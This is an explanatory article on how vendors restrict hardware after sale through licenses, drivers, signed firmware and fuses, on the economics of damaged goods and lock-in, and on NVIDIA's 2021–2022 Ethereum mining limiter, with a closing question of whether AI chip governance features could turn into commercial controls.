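# Vendor software locks on owned hardware, and whether AI chip governance features would become commercial controls

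## What is a software lock on hardware the buyer owns?

In February 2021 NVIDIA, the largest designer of graphics chips, launched the GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card. It ran games at full speed but mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed because its driver software detected the mining calculation and slowed it down, as NVIDIA's Matt Wuebbling explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021).

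A software lock uses software, firmware or a cryptographic key to limit what a device can do after its maker has sold it. (Firmware is the low-level software, stored on the device, that starts and controls the hardware.) The buyer owns the device outright and may resell it or take it apart, but cannot use some of what it could do. Phones, printers, tractors and processors carry such locks. The mechanisms behind them often serve security as well, and the two purposes can be hard to separate. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, where mechanisms on the chip keep unauthorized applications off the phone. This protects the owner from malware and also protects Apple's app store.

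### Four layers of restriction

A vendor can restrict a device it has sold through the license terms, the driver, the firmware, or the silicon.

License terms are the lightest of these. A graphics card needs a driver, the program through which the operating system and applications use the card, and the driver comes with a contract. NVIDIA's February 2025 driver license bars data centers from using the driver for GeForce cards, the company's consumer line, and forbids users to bypass any technical limitation in the driver. A user who breaks a term loses the license automatically, without notice, and must destroy every copy of the software. The cards still work in a data center, but a company that uses them there risks a legal dispute. NVIDIA can change the terms with each new driver, and it has done so. An older GeForce license had the same data center ban but made an exception for blockchain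 processing, which the 2025 license does not. A buyer can get around a license restriction without any engineering, by ignoring the clause and taking the legal risk, negotiating a different contract, or finding a driver that somebody else wrote.

A check inside the driver enforces the restriction instead of just stating it, and the vendor can tighten or loosen it with any update. NVIDIA accidentally removed the RTX 3060's mining limit in a developer driver and restored it in a later release, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. But a driver runs on the owner's computer, where the owner can tamper with it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* pointed out when NVIDIA announced the limit that miners had to crack only one driver, and any RTX 3060 using that driver could then mine without the limit.

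Signed firmware removes that way out. In September 2014, Andy Ritger of NVIDIA wrote to the volunteers who had long maintained Nouveau, an open-source driver for the company's cards. From the Maxwell generation of chips onward, he explained in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (2014), certain functions would be available only to firmware that NVIDIA had signed. He expected the short list of functions to grow with later generations and suspected that the decision would be unpopular. Open-source 3D graphics on the GTX 900 cards, which use Maxwell chips, had to wait until NVIDIA released the signed files (Phoronix, *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git*). Even then, Nouveau could not raise the cards' clock speed. Cards from the next generation, Pascal, would also stay at their start-up speed under Nouveau, which is usually very low (Phoronix, *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise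 For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*). Only the vendor can issue a firmware change that the chip will accept, so an owner who wants to remove the restriction has to find a flaw in the firmware or the checking process, or obtain the vendor's secret key.

The last layer is physical. A chip contains fuses, microscopic links that an electric pulse can permanently blow, and each one records a zero or a one. The maker can disable a block of circuits by blowing the right fuses at the factory. Firmware can later blow any spare fuses the maker has left, but even the maker cannot undo a blown fuse without opening the package and working on the silicon. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100 AI chip, rates attacks that open the package to probe a modern GPU as difficult and very likely to ruin it. A vendor that hopes to sell the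 missing function later therefore has to leave the circuits intact, behind a check that its own key can satisfy.

### How a chip checks a signature

The third layer rests on a piece of mathematics called a digital signature, which works with a pair of matching numbers.

1. The vendor generates the pair. It keeps one number secret, the signing key, and builds the other, the public key, into every chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite.
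2. When the vendor finishes a version of the firmware, it uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of digits that fits that exact file and no other.
3. At start-up a small permanent program in the chip checks the signature against the public key. The public key is enough for checking signatures but useless for making them, so an owner who reads it out of the chip gains nothing.
4. If the signature fits, the firmware runs, and usually goes on to check the next piece of software. If someone has altered a single digit of the file, or signed it with a different key, the check fails.

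In secure boot, the chip performs this check at start-up and runs only firmware that passes. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, a small security processor first goes through its own secure boot. It then checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for a second processor, which manages the rest of the GPU, and starts that processor only if the signature is valid. *Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a similar design in Huawei's Ascend AI chips, with a vendor key written into fuses during manufacture and a control processor that checks the maker's signature on the firmware at every start.

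The effect of a failed check depends on the design. In the strictest case, the chip does not start at all, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as an extreme form of throttling. The Maxwell cards still worked with unsigned firmware, but slowly and with some functions unavailable.

A signature check alone would not stop an owner from removing a new restriction by reinstalling older firmware, because the older firmware also has a valid signature. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes the usual remedy, a counter in the chip that can only increase and that stores the lowest version number the chip will accept. Fuses suit such a counter because a blown fuse can't be restored. Once an update raises the counter, the chip rejects any version below the new minimum, even if it is validly signed. Security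 engineers want this because it stops attackers from reinstalling old versions with known vulnerabilities. It also means that an owner may be unable to uninstall a restriction that arrives by update.

### Attestation

Secure boot settles what a chip will run. Attestation lets somebody else find out what it is running, and trust the answer.

Each H100 has its own secret number, burned into fuses at the factory. Gu and colleagues conclude from the available evidence that only one security processor inside the chip can read it. When the chip starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, puts it in a report, and signs the report with a key derived from the secret number. The outside party then checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer, which exposes a report that did not come from a real chip. It also compares the fingerprint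 with that of the software it expected, which shows whether someone has swapped the firmware.

A chip can keep running after it fails attestation. The consequence usually comes from whoever requested the report, who can withhold data or a service. CNAS mentions multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating; a cheater's computer still works, but it may not be allowed into the match. NVIDIA mainly uses attestation for confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the cloud company whose machines process it. In this mode, the GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after attestation passes, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

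A customer who rents a GPU on another continent has good reason to want such a report. But the technique would work equally well for a vendor that wanted to know which software its customers run and to make support or cloud services conditional on it.

### Control follows the key

A buyer may own and physically possess a chip and still be unable to run firmware on it that the holder of the signing key has not approved. The key holder can approve whatever firmware it likes, even from the other side of the world, so it, rather than the owner, controls the device.

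Secure boot can leave the owner in control. Many personal computers use it but let the owner add their own key or turn the check off. The H100's security processor, by contrast, checks for NVIDIA's signature. Petrie warns that anyone who steals a manufacturer's signing key, or persuades an employee to misuse it, can make altered firmware look legitimate on every chip that trusts that key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the designer's own "usual authority to sign firmware updates" as something that parties to a treaty would have to guard against, probably with a secure way of revoking keys.

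A manufacturer can keep control of a chip even when a second party has its own key. In Petrie's design, a chip computes only while it has a current license that a regulator has signed with its own key. The chip checks that signature using the regulator's public key, which Petrie stores in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from tampering. The manufacturer could therefore sign new firmware that contains a different public key or has no license check at all. The regulator would decide who gets a license only as long as the manufacturer kept signing firmware that requires one.

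The key holder's power is limited because most chips go on running the firmware they already have, so an owner who declines an update keeps the old terms. Petrie ran into this problem when he wanted to add a restriction to AI chips already in customers' hands, and suggested that governments might compel the update or that owners might have to install it to keep their warranty. An owner cannot keep the old terms by declining updates if the chip needs a new license at regular intervals.

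### Locks, defects and the two commercial purposes

A disabled part of a chip is locked only if it would work when turned on. Chipmakers commonly switch off a section with a manufacturing flaw and sell the rest as a cheaper model, but that section isn't locked, because no key could make it work. The RTX 3060's mining speed was locked, since a developer driver released by accident was enough to restore it. NVIDIA gave a different account of its CMP line, the cards it made for miners. Wuebbling wrote that they did not meet the specifications for a GeForce card, so they took no GeForce cards away from gamers. Buyers can't easily check claims like this, because a blown fuse looks the same whether or not the circuits behind it work, and the maker has the test results.

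GeForce and CMP are an example of market segmentation, which means selling versions of one product to different groups of buyers at different prices. NVIDIA wanted gamers to buy GeForce cards and miners to buy CMP cards, and the limiter made GeForce less attractive to miners. Miners who disliked this could still buy another company's card.

Lock-in means that customers would lose so much by leaving a vendor, or by using rival parts or services, that few do it. Maxwell owners who wanted to replace NVIDIA's driver with Nouveau were in that position. They could switch legally and for free, but their cards would lose most of their speed. Signing the firmware had this effect whatever NVIDIA's reason for doing it. Segmentation sorts customers when they buy, while lock-in affects them afterwards, so a vendor can practice either without the other. If one company holds the key, it can use the same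 signature check for both.

### Governance features

A governance feature is a function in an AI chip meant to verify or enforce a public rule, such as a limit on where the chip may go. Researchers call it a hardware-enabled mechanism. Examples include location verification, in which a chip proves roughly where it is, and the operating license, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November 2026, the US Congress was considering location checks for exported AI chips as part of its annual defense bill. Without waiting for the law, NVIDIA said on November 30 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the location and identity of their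 GPUs (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software was opt-in when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* first described it.

People ask whether AI chip governance features could become commercial locks because both would use the same signing keys and start-up checks, quite possibly controlled by the same party. A chip that needs a license to run stops in the same way whether its owner lacks an export approval or has missed a payment. CNAS describes the license key as coming from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)" and notes that hardware licenses of this sort already exist in some commercial settings.

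## Why do vendors disable hardware they have already built?

Disabling part of a finished product rarely saves its maker money, and sometimes it costs extra. It can still be profitable, because the maker can sell the weakened version more cheaply to people who would never buy the full one, while keeping the full one expensive for everybody else. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) called such products "damaged goods" and argued that manufacturers make them to charge different buyers different prices, which can leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

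A vendor that wants to charge two prices for one product has to tell its buyers apart and stop those who pay less from reselling to those who pay more. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) lists these among the most important conditions for charging different prices. A damaged good, meaning a version with some function disabled, helps meet both conditions. Buyers sort themselves by the version they choose, and customers who need the missing function have little use for a resold copy of the cheaper version.

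### A slow printer and a missing math unit

In 1990 IBM released the LaserPrinter E, which printed five pages a minute instead of the ten of its standard LaserPrinter. Tech Monitor reported at the launch that the E cost $1,500. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), PC Magazine found the two printers identical except for a few chips IBM had added to the cheaper one to slow it down. *Damaged Durable Goods* (Hahn, 2002) attributes the slowing to firmware and adds that the E clearly cost more to make. Tech Monitor's report doesn't quite fit this story, since it describes a five-page engine supplied by Okidata. But it also mentions that owners could convert the E into the ten-page model, which is easier to explain if the two were the same machine.

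Intel's 486 processor, which shipped in volume from late 1989, had a built-in unit for floating-point arithmetic, which spreadsheets and design programs rely on. In mid-1991 Intel introduced the 486SX, with that unit disabled. A rumor held that these were 486 chips whose math units had failed testing. A commenter on OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, who identified himself as Intel's product engineer for the first two versions of the 486SX, said this was false. He wrote that a single wire in the package disabled the unit, that Intel never tested whether it worked, and that very few chips were faulty at the time. By his account, Intel wanted to reach the low end of the market without lowering the price of its flagship, mainly because of competition from AMD.

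This claim comes from a blog comment written more than twenty years later, but the dates support it. Faulty chips would have been most common in the first eighteen months, when Intel sold no 486SX. An owner who later wanted the math unit could buy a 487, which was a full 486 with its pins wired differently. Installing it switched off the 486SX beside it, so the owner had paid for two 486 processors and was using one.

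Disabling a feature can take little ingenuity. Sharp sold a DVD player in the United States that could play European discs, but the plastic cover of its remote control hid the necessary button. Enthusiasts got the function back by cutting a hole in the cover. In the lecture slides *Versioning Information*, Varian (1998) advised students who might one day design products to "make sure you can turn features off!"

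### The arithmetic of a lock

Suppose a graphics card costs 500 to make and adding a lock costs nothing. Of 100 possible buyers, 10 are data centers, which value the full card at 10,000 and a restricted one at 3,000. The other 90 are gamers, who value either card at 1,500 because the lock doesn't affect anything they use.

If the vendor can set only one price, it has two sensible choices. At 1,500 everybody buys, and it earns 100 × (1,500 − 500) = 100,000. At 10,000 only the data centers buy, and it earns 10 × (10,000 − 500) = 95,000. So it charges 1,500, and each data center pays 8,500 less than the card is worth to it.

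With a lock, the vendor sells the restricted card at 1,500. It can't charge 10,000 for the full card, because a data center could instead buy the restricted one, which is worth 3,000 to it, and gain 1,500. The data center must gain at least as much from the full card, so the vendor can charge at most 10,000 − 1,500 = 8,500. The vendor then earns 8,000 from each of the 10 data centers and 1,000 from each of the 90 gamers, for a total of 170,000. The extra 70,000 all comes from the data centers, each of which pays 7,000 more for the same card than it would without the lock.

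If there are instead 20 data centers and 80 gamers, a single price of 1,500 still earns the vendor 100,000. But a price of 10,000 now earns 20 × 9,500 = 190,000, so the vendor charges that and the gamers go without. With a lock, the vendor again charges 1,500 and 8,500, and earns 20 × 8,000 + 80 × 1,000 = 240,000. The data centers save 1,500 each and the gamers get cards, though at a price equal to what the cards are worth to them.

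| | 10 data centers, 90 gamers | 20 data centers, 80 gamers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Profit at that price | 100,000 | 190,000 |
| Prices with a lock (restricted / full) | 1,500 / 8,500 | 1,500 / 8,500 |
| Profit with a lock | 170,000 | 240,000 |
| Effect of the lock on each data center | pays 7,000 more | pays 1,500 less |
| Effect of the lock on gamers | none | they can buy a card |

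Hahn proved the general result for two kinds of buyer. If the damaged version brings in people whom the old price excluded, nobody loses. If the vendor was already serving everyone, the conclusion reverses. A single customer can determine which case applies. With 11 data centers and 89 gamers, a price of 10,000 earns the vendor 104,500, more than the 100,000 it would earn by selling to everyone. Without a lock it would therefore exclude the gamers, so the lock helps the data centers. With only ten data centers, the lock would have hurt them. Outsiders rarely know what a vendor would have charged without its lock, so a claim that the lock helps customers is hard to check.

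Even in the first market, vendors can defend the lock by pointing out that the example ignores the cost of designing the card. If that cost were 120,000, a vendor limited to one price would lose money and might never make the card, while a vendor with a lock would make a profit. According to *Personalised Pricing*, economists generally view charging different prices favourably, partly because it helps sellers recover such fixed costs.

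However, the example favors locks by assuming that gamers lose nothing from them. In Varian's slides, 40 buyers value a fast program at $100 and a slow one at $40, while 60 others value them at $50 and $30. Selling only the fast program, at $50, brings in $5,000. Selling the fast one at $90 and the slow one at $30 brings in $5,400, but the 60 buyers now get the slow program instead of the fast one. The seller gains $400 and the buyers lose a total of $1,600, so three quarters of the buyers' loss benefits nobody.

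### If somebody breaks the lock

Suppose anyone can now unlock a restricted card for free. Data centers stop paying 8,500 and buy the 1,500 card instead, and the vendor's profit drops to 100,000 in both markets.

With 10 data centers, no other single price would earn the vendor more, so it keeps selling the cheap card and each data center saves 7,000. With 20, the vendor can restore its profit to 190,000 by withdrawing the cheap card and charging everyone 10,000. Gamers then lose their supply of new cards, and data centers pay 1,500 more than they did before anybody broke the lock. Each data center still had good reason to unlock its own cards, since one customer holding back would hardly have kept the cheap card on sale.

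Most locks fall between perfect and useless. Suppose breaking one costs a data center *k* per card in engineering or legal risk. The vendor can then charge up to 1,500 + *k* for the full card, to a maximum of 8,500 when *k* reaches 7,000. In the first market, any positive *k* raises profit, to 100,000 + 10*k*. In the second, profit is 100,000 + 20*k*, so keeping the cheap card on sale beats the single price only if *k* is more than 4,500. A restriction with no technical enforcement, such as NVIDIA's data center clause, can therefore support a price gap about as large as the cost customers expect from ignoring it.

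### Which restrictions pay

A restriction generally raises profit only if it lowers the product's value proportionally more for the buyers who value it most. Much of the early theory, beginning with *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978), assumed that a drop in quality lowers every buyer's valuation by the same proportion. Under that assumption, a vendor would damage a product only if doing so saved money. For example, if a lock halved the card's value for everyone, gamers would pay 750 for the locked card and data centers would value it at 5,000. The vendor could then charge no more than 5,750 for the full card, or data centers would buy the locked one instead. Profit would be 75,000 in the first market and 125,000 in the second, well below what a single price earns in either.

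*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the exact condition under which selling both versions raises profit. It uses the ratio of a buyer's value for the damaged version to their value for the full version, after subtracting the cost of making the damaged version from both. Selling both is more profitable if this ratio falls as buyers' valuations rise, around the price the vendor would otherwise charge. In the worked example, the ratio falls from 1 for gamers (1,000/1,000) to about 0.26 for data centers (2,500/9,500). Whether buyers also gain still depends on whether the damaged version brings in people who would otherwise go without.

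In McAfee's analysis, the ideal restriction makes the damaged version worth no more to a rich buyer than to a poor one. If data centers valued the restricted card at only 1,500, the vendor could charge them the full 10,000 and earn 185,000 in the first market and 270,000 in the second. Each data center would lose the 1,500 it kept in the earlier calculation. A vendor that targets a lock more precisely at rich buyers therefore has to share less of the gain with them.

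McAfee thought Windows XP Home came close to the ideal, because the features it lacked were mainly those that corporate networks need. The editions of Microsoft Office 2003 did not fit, and he conceded that the theory did little to explain them.

### Cheap devices and expensive supplies

Lock-in can be profitable even when the vendor makes nothing on the device itself. Suppose a printer costs 200 to make, its cartridges cost 10 each, and a typical owner uses 20 of them. Serving that owner costs the vendor 400. The vendor breaks even whether it charges 200 for the printer and 10 per cartridge, or 50 for the printer and 17.50 per cartridge. Because cartridge purchases track use, the second scheme charges light users less and heavy users more. Someone who uses 5 cartridges pays 137.50 instead of 250, and someone who uses 40 pays 750 instead of 600.

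The scheme works only if the vendor can lock rival cartridges out of its printers. Otherwise, a company that makes only cartridges could sell them for 11 and leave the vendor with a loss of 150 on every printer. Printer makers therefore put chips in their cartridges, and some have gone to court over copies of those chips.

An owner can buy another brand of printer, but loses the old printer, any unused cartridges and some time. These losses, which economists call switching costs, limit how far a vendor can raise its prices for existing customers. If switching would cost an owner $60 and the owner still has 15 cartridges to buy, the vendor can add up to $4 to the price of each before switching becomes cheaper than staying. The limit is much higher for a company that has written its software for one maker's hardware.

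Economists disagree about whether this harms buyers. Some argue that competition for the first sale protects buyers. Those who expect expensive cartridges will insist on a cheap printer, and if one maker won't sell them one, another will. In the example, the typical owner pays 150 extra for cartridges but paid 150 less for the printer.

In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak used this reasoning to defend restricting the supply of spare parts to independent firms that repaired its copiers. It argued that because it faced competition in selling copiers, it could not have the power to exploit their owners over repairs. The US Supreme Court refused to accept this as a rule that would settle the case without a trial. It reasoned that buyers may be unable to work out a machine's lifetime cost in advance, and that owners who face high switching costs may put up with a price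 rise.

The argument from competition is strongest for customers who buy often and calculate their costs, as a cloud company ordering thousands of servers presumably does. It is weak when a vendor has many existing owners and few new customers, because a price rise then brings in a lot of money from the owners and deters few new ones. Even when the discount on the printer is fair, owners who pay 17.50 for something that costs 10 will print less than they otherwise would.

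### What the worked example leaves out

In the example, every card goes straight from the vendor to its final user. In practice, data centers replace their cards every few years and sell the old ones, which then compete with the vendor's new cards, both full and restricted. Tech Monitor reported that the commentator John Dvorak thought Intel had designed the 486SX and 487 to keep second-hand 486s off the market, because the upgrade left the old processor in the machine. But owners could still remove the idle chip and sell it. A lock that tied a card to its first buyer would prevent resale more effectively, but buyers would pay less for a card they couldn't resell.

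The example also assumes only one round of sales. Once the vendor in the second market has sold to all 20 data centers at 10,000, it gains by cutting the price to 1,500 and selling to the gamers too. Data centers that expect this will wait. Hahn showed that selling a damaged version can solve this problem, because the vendor has much less reason to cut the price later if the gamers already have restricted cards. In his model this makes damage profitable more often but beneficial less often, since without it the poorer buyers would have got the full product after a delay. A vendor that says its lock lets it serve excluded customers may only be serving them sooner, with a worse product.

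Hahn's result holds only if the vendor has no reason to sell those early buyers an upgrade later. A blown fuse meets that condition better than a lock does, because the vendor can lift a lock with a key at almost no cost. Customers of a scheme such as Intel On Demand, which charged to unlock processor functions after purchase, could reasonably hope the price of the key would fall.

Controlling repairs can also let a vendor capture the buyer's gain from a purchase. A data center that pays 8,500 for a card worth 10,000 to it gains 1,500. If only the vendor can repair the card, and the owner learns the price when the card fails, the vendor can take that entire gain by charging 1,500 above cost for the repair.

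A vendor that can change a card after the sale could demand more money from its owner. Tesla sold a 60 kWh car with the same battery as the 75 kWh version and used software to limit its capacity. According to the University of Groningen column, when drivers in Florida had to evacuate in 2017, cars sold as the smaller model suddenly had the full 75 kWh, and it appeared that Tesla could control this remotely. A vendor with that kind of access could also remove capacity. In the worked example, a data center that already owned a full card would pay up to 7,000 to stop the vendor from restricting it, but a data center that foresaw such a demand would pay only 1,500 for the full card in the first place. The vendor therefore has a commercial reason to give up the power to add restrictions later, provided that customers can see it has done so.

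Finally, the example has a single vendor. McAfee points out that in a competitive market only the full version would be on sale, because the damaged one costs no less to make. If a second company offered data centers an equally good card at 2,000, nobody would pay 8,500. Intel did disable chips in response to a competitor, but AMD's 386 processors threatened Intel only at the low end. A vendor with no close rival at the high end can keep its prices up there. Its customers can't threaten to buy elsewhere, so it doesn't need to discount the first sale to make up for what they will later overpay on repairs or renewals.

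## What happened when NVIDIA slowed mining on its gaming cards?

NVIDIA slowed Ethereum mining on most of its new gaming cards for a little over a year, until a mining software company found a way around the restriction. Card prices fell in that time, but mostly for other reasons. The separate cards NVIDIA made for miners brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

Ethereum miners repeated one fixed calculation for a chance to earn newly issued ether, the network's currency, and graphics cards do this well. When the price of ether soared in 2021, demand for the cards rose sharply during a worldwide chip shortage, and for a while they were almost impossible to buy, according to Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022).

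### The handshake and the leaked driver

On February 18, 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale at $329, NVIDIA announced a limiter that would halve the new card's mining speed. It would not affect cards already sold. The company first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then told PC Gamer, more carefully, that end users could not remove it from the driver because a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented this (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*).

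In a handshake like this, each part usually checks that the others are genuine before working with them. That would address the worry that miners needed to crack only one driver, since the card could refuse to work with an altered driver. Tom's Hardware explained in *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter* (2021) that NVIDIA had also encrypted its cards' firmware since the previous generation, so owners could not read it out, change it and load it back.

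The limit failed within a month. In mid-March NVIDIA released a beta driver for developers, and testers found that an RTX 3060 running it mined at more than 41 megahashes (million attempts) per second. The card's previous best was 21.7, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies had already spread online, as HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

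Nobody had to break the handshake for this to happen, because the driver came from NVIDIA and the card presumably accepted it as genuine. Checking who made a piece of software doesn't protect against the maker's own mistakes. The leak was much less useful to a mining farm than to a gamer with one card, because in a computer with several RTX 3060s, only the primary card ran at full speed. bit-tech wondered whether the leak was deliberate, but NVIDIA said otherwise.

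NVIDIA couldn't recall the copies of the leaked driver, so it changed the cards. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May needed a newer driver with an updated limiter, according to the release notes quoted in HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. People who had bought earlier cards could keep using the leaked driver.

On May 18, 2021, NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards (The Block, *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners*, 2021). Because these models had first gone on sale without it, Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Cards that people already owned kept their full mining speed. The top model, the RTX 3090, did too (PCWorld, *Nvidia nerfs crypto coin mining*).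 By February 2022, nearly all the desktop GeForce cards NVIDIA shipped from that generation had the limiter.

### Why recognizing mining is hard

With an on/off lock, such as the operating license Petrie proposes, the chip only has to check a signature and a date, whatever the owner is computing.

Mining programs carried no signature that the limiter could check, so the driver had to infer from the card's activity whether the owner was mining. Wuebbling wrote that it detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm. A detector like this can miss a miner or slow down somebody who is doing something else, and making it stricter to reduce the first error generally increases the second.

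If 100 of every 1,000 programs running on these cards are mining, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would slow 95 mining programs and 18 others. About one in six of the slowed programs would not be mining, and their users would have reason to complain. NVIDIA had reason to worry about such errors because people also use its cards for weather simulation and gene sequencing, and it sells them partly on being programmable.

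Miners can also respond by rewriting their software whenever they like, while NVIDIA has to wait for its next driver and then hope that owners install it. Miners can see the card's speed, so they know at once whether a change helped. Someone trying to forge a signature gets no such feedback, because a near miss fails in the same way as a wild guess. Tom's Hardware predicted the day after the announcement that miners might switch to currencies the limiter didn't cover, or that a clever programmer might disguise the mining.

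On/off locks fail too, but the vendor can then fix the flaw or replace a stolen key, whereas a detector must keep up with every new program.

Ethereum mining was fairly easy to detect. It used a single public algorithm, and the network rejected any wrong answer, so miners could change how they did the calculation but not its result. Training large AI models would be harder for a chip to detect and slow without also slowing other work. Developers change their training methods all the time, and most of the arithmetic is the same kind that a chip does when it runs a finished model.

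### From half speed to full speed

The workarounds came in stages. By August 15, 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner had raised the speed of limited cards from 50% of normal to 68–70% without disabling the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Another program used the idle part of the card to mine a second currency at the same time. Somebody also released an "unlocker" that turned out to be malware.

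In February 2022, hackers tried to extort NVIDIA into removing the limiter. NVIDIA discovered on February 23 that intruders had stolen employees' credentials and proprietary information from its network. A little-known group called Lapsus$ said it had about a terabyte of the company's data and demanded that NVIDIA remove the limiter, as TechTarget reported in *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022). NVIDIA refused. The group then demanded that NVIDIA also make its drivers open source, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*, and leaked some of the stolen data.

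In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had committed offenses against NVIDIA and other companies, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023). "Convicted" is not quite right for the older one, Arion Kurtaj, because he had been found unfit to stand trial after doctors assessed him. The jury decided only whether he had carried out the hacks. That December he received an indefinite hospital order and the 17-year-old received a youth rehabilitation order, according to the City of London Police.

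The attack did not unlock any cards, but NVIDIA was a sensible target. Only NVIDIA could lift the limit on every card with one release, so the hackers stood to gain more by threatening the company than by attacking any number of cards. Any company that can unlock all its customers' hardware at once is open to the same kind of threat.

On May 7, 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced a full bypass that could restore limited cards to 100% of their Ethereum speed (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). When Tom's Hardware tested the software, an RTX 3080 Ti that had managed 77 megahashes per second ran steadily at 108 to 110 (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). Two newer models, the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash later got those cards to 90% of their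 speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

By then there was little left to gain from mining. Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day, so a buyer would have needed nearly a year to recover its price, and Ethereum's developers planned to abolish mining within months. They did so late on September 14, 2022, Pacific time, in an upgrade known as the Merge, which left the limiter with no Ethereum mining to slow. Ethereum stopped rewarding computation and began choosing who adds transactions from among people who put up ether as a deposit.

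### Were the mining cards any good?

The CMP cards, which NVIDIA announced on the same day as the limiter, had no display outputs. Wuebbling said this improved airflow and let miners pack them more densely, and that lower voltages and clock speeds made them more efficient.

AnandTech compared them with GeForce cards and found the opposite. The table below uses its figures and adds two columns for how a GeForce card would perform at 50% and 70% of its normal speed. The comparison is rough because the CMP numbers came from NVIDIA and the GeForce numbers from Minerstat, a mining site, and because a limited card may draw less power than the table shows.

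| Card | Full speed (megahashes per second) | At 50% | At 70% | Power at full speed (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 98 | 49 | 69 | 224 |
| RTX 3070 | 62 | 31 | 43 | 117 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60 | 30 | 42 | 120 |
| CMP 90HX | 86 | – | – | 320 |
| CMP 50HX | 45 | – | – | 250 |
| CMP 40HX | 36 | – | – | 185 |
| CMP 30HX | 26 | – | – | 125 |

Even at half speed, an RTX 3060 Ti would have mined faster than the smallest CMP card on about the same power. At 70% speed, it would also have beaten the 40HX while using 65 fewer watts. AnandTech thought the CMP cards made financial sense only at very low prices, around $600 for the 90HX. Miners could also hope to resell GeForce cards to gamers, but not CMP cards, which had no display outputs.

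In *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*, NVIDIA reported $155 million of CMP revenue for the quarter that ended in spring 2021 and forecast $400 million for the next. The full-year figures in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* imply that the next quarter brought in about $266 million, a third less than the forecast. Revenue then fell to $105 million and $24 million in the following two quarters. CMP revenue for the year totaled $550 million, out of company revenue of $26.9 billion.

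PC Gamer, in *Nvidia's latest earnings report contains some good news for gamers*, took the last of these figures as a sign that demand from miners was drying up. That may be part of the explanation, but the steepest fall in dollars came in the quarter when NBMiner got GeForce cards to about 70% of their full mining speed. Miners who could buy a fast gaming card and resell it later had little reason to buy anything else.

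### Did gamers get more cards?

CoinDesk (2022) calculated that asking prices for popular models on eBay fell by 37% between May 2021 and late April 2022. NVIDIA extended the limiter in May 2021, which suggests the limiter may have helped, but the Chinese authorities also renewed their crackdown on mining that month.

The limiter does not explain the rest of the fall well, because most of the decline came after it had lost much of its effect. Prices for ten major models dropped by 7.4% in January 2022, 9.5% in February and 12% in March, or about 26% in all. CoinDesk attributed the acceleration to the falling price of ether and to tests of the new system that would make mining cards useless. Supply was also improving, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2022 that shortages were easing.

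Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, found that second-hand prices of the best cards for mining Ethereum moved with ether's daily returns. This supports the idea that miners were pushing prices up, and that a slump in ether would lower them without any action by NVIDIA. It doesn't settle whether the limiter also had an effect. The best test would probably be to compare resale prices of the labeled and unlabeled versions of the same model, which are equally good for games and differ mainly in mining speed.

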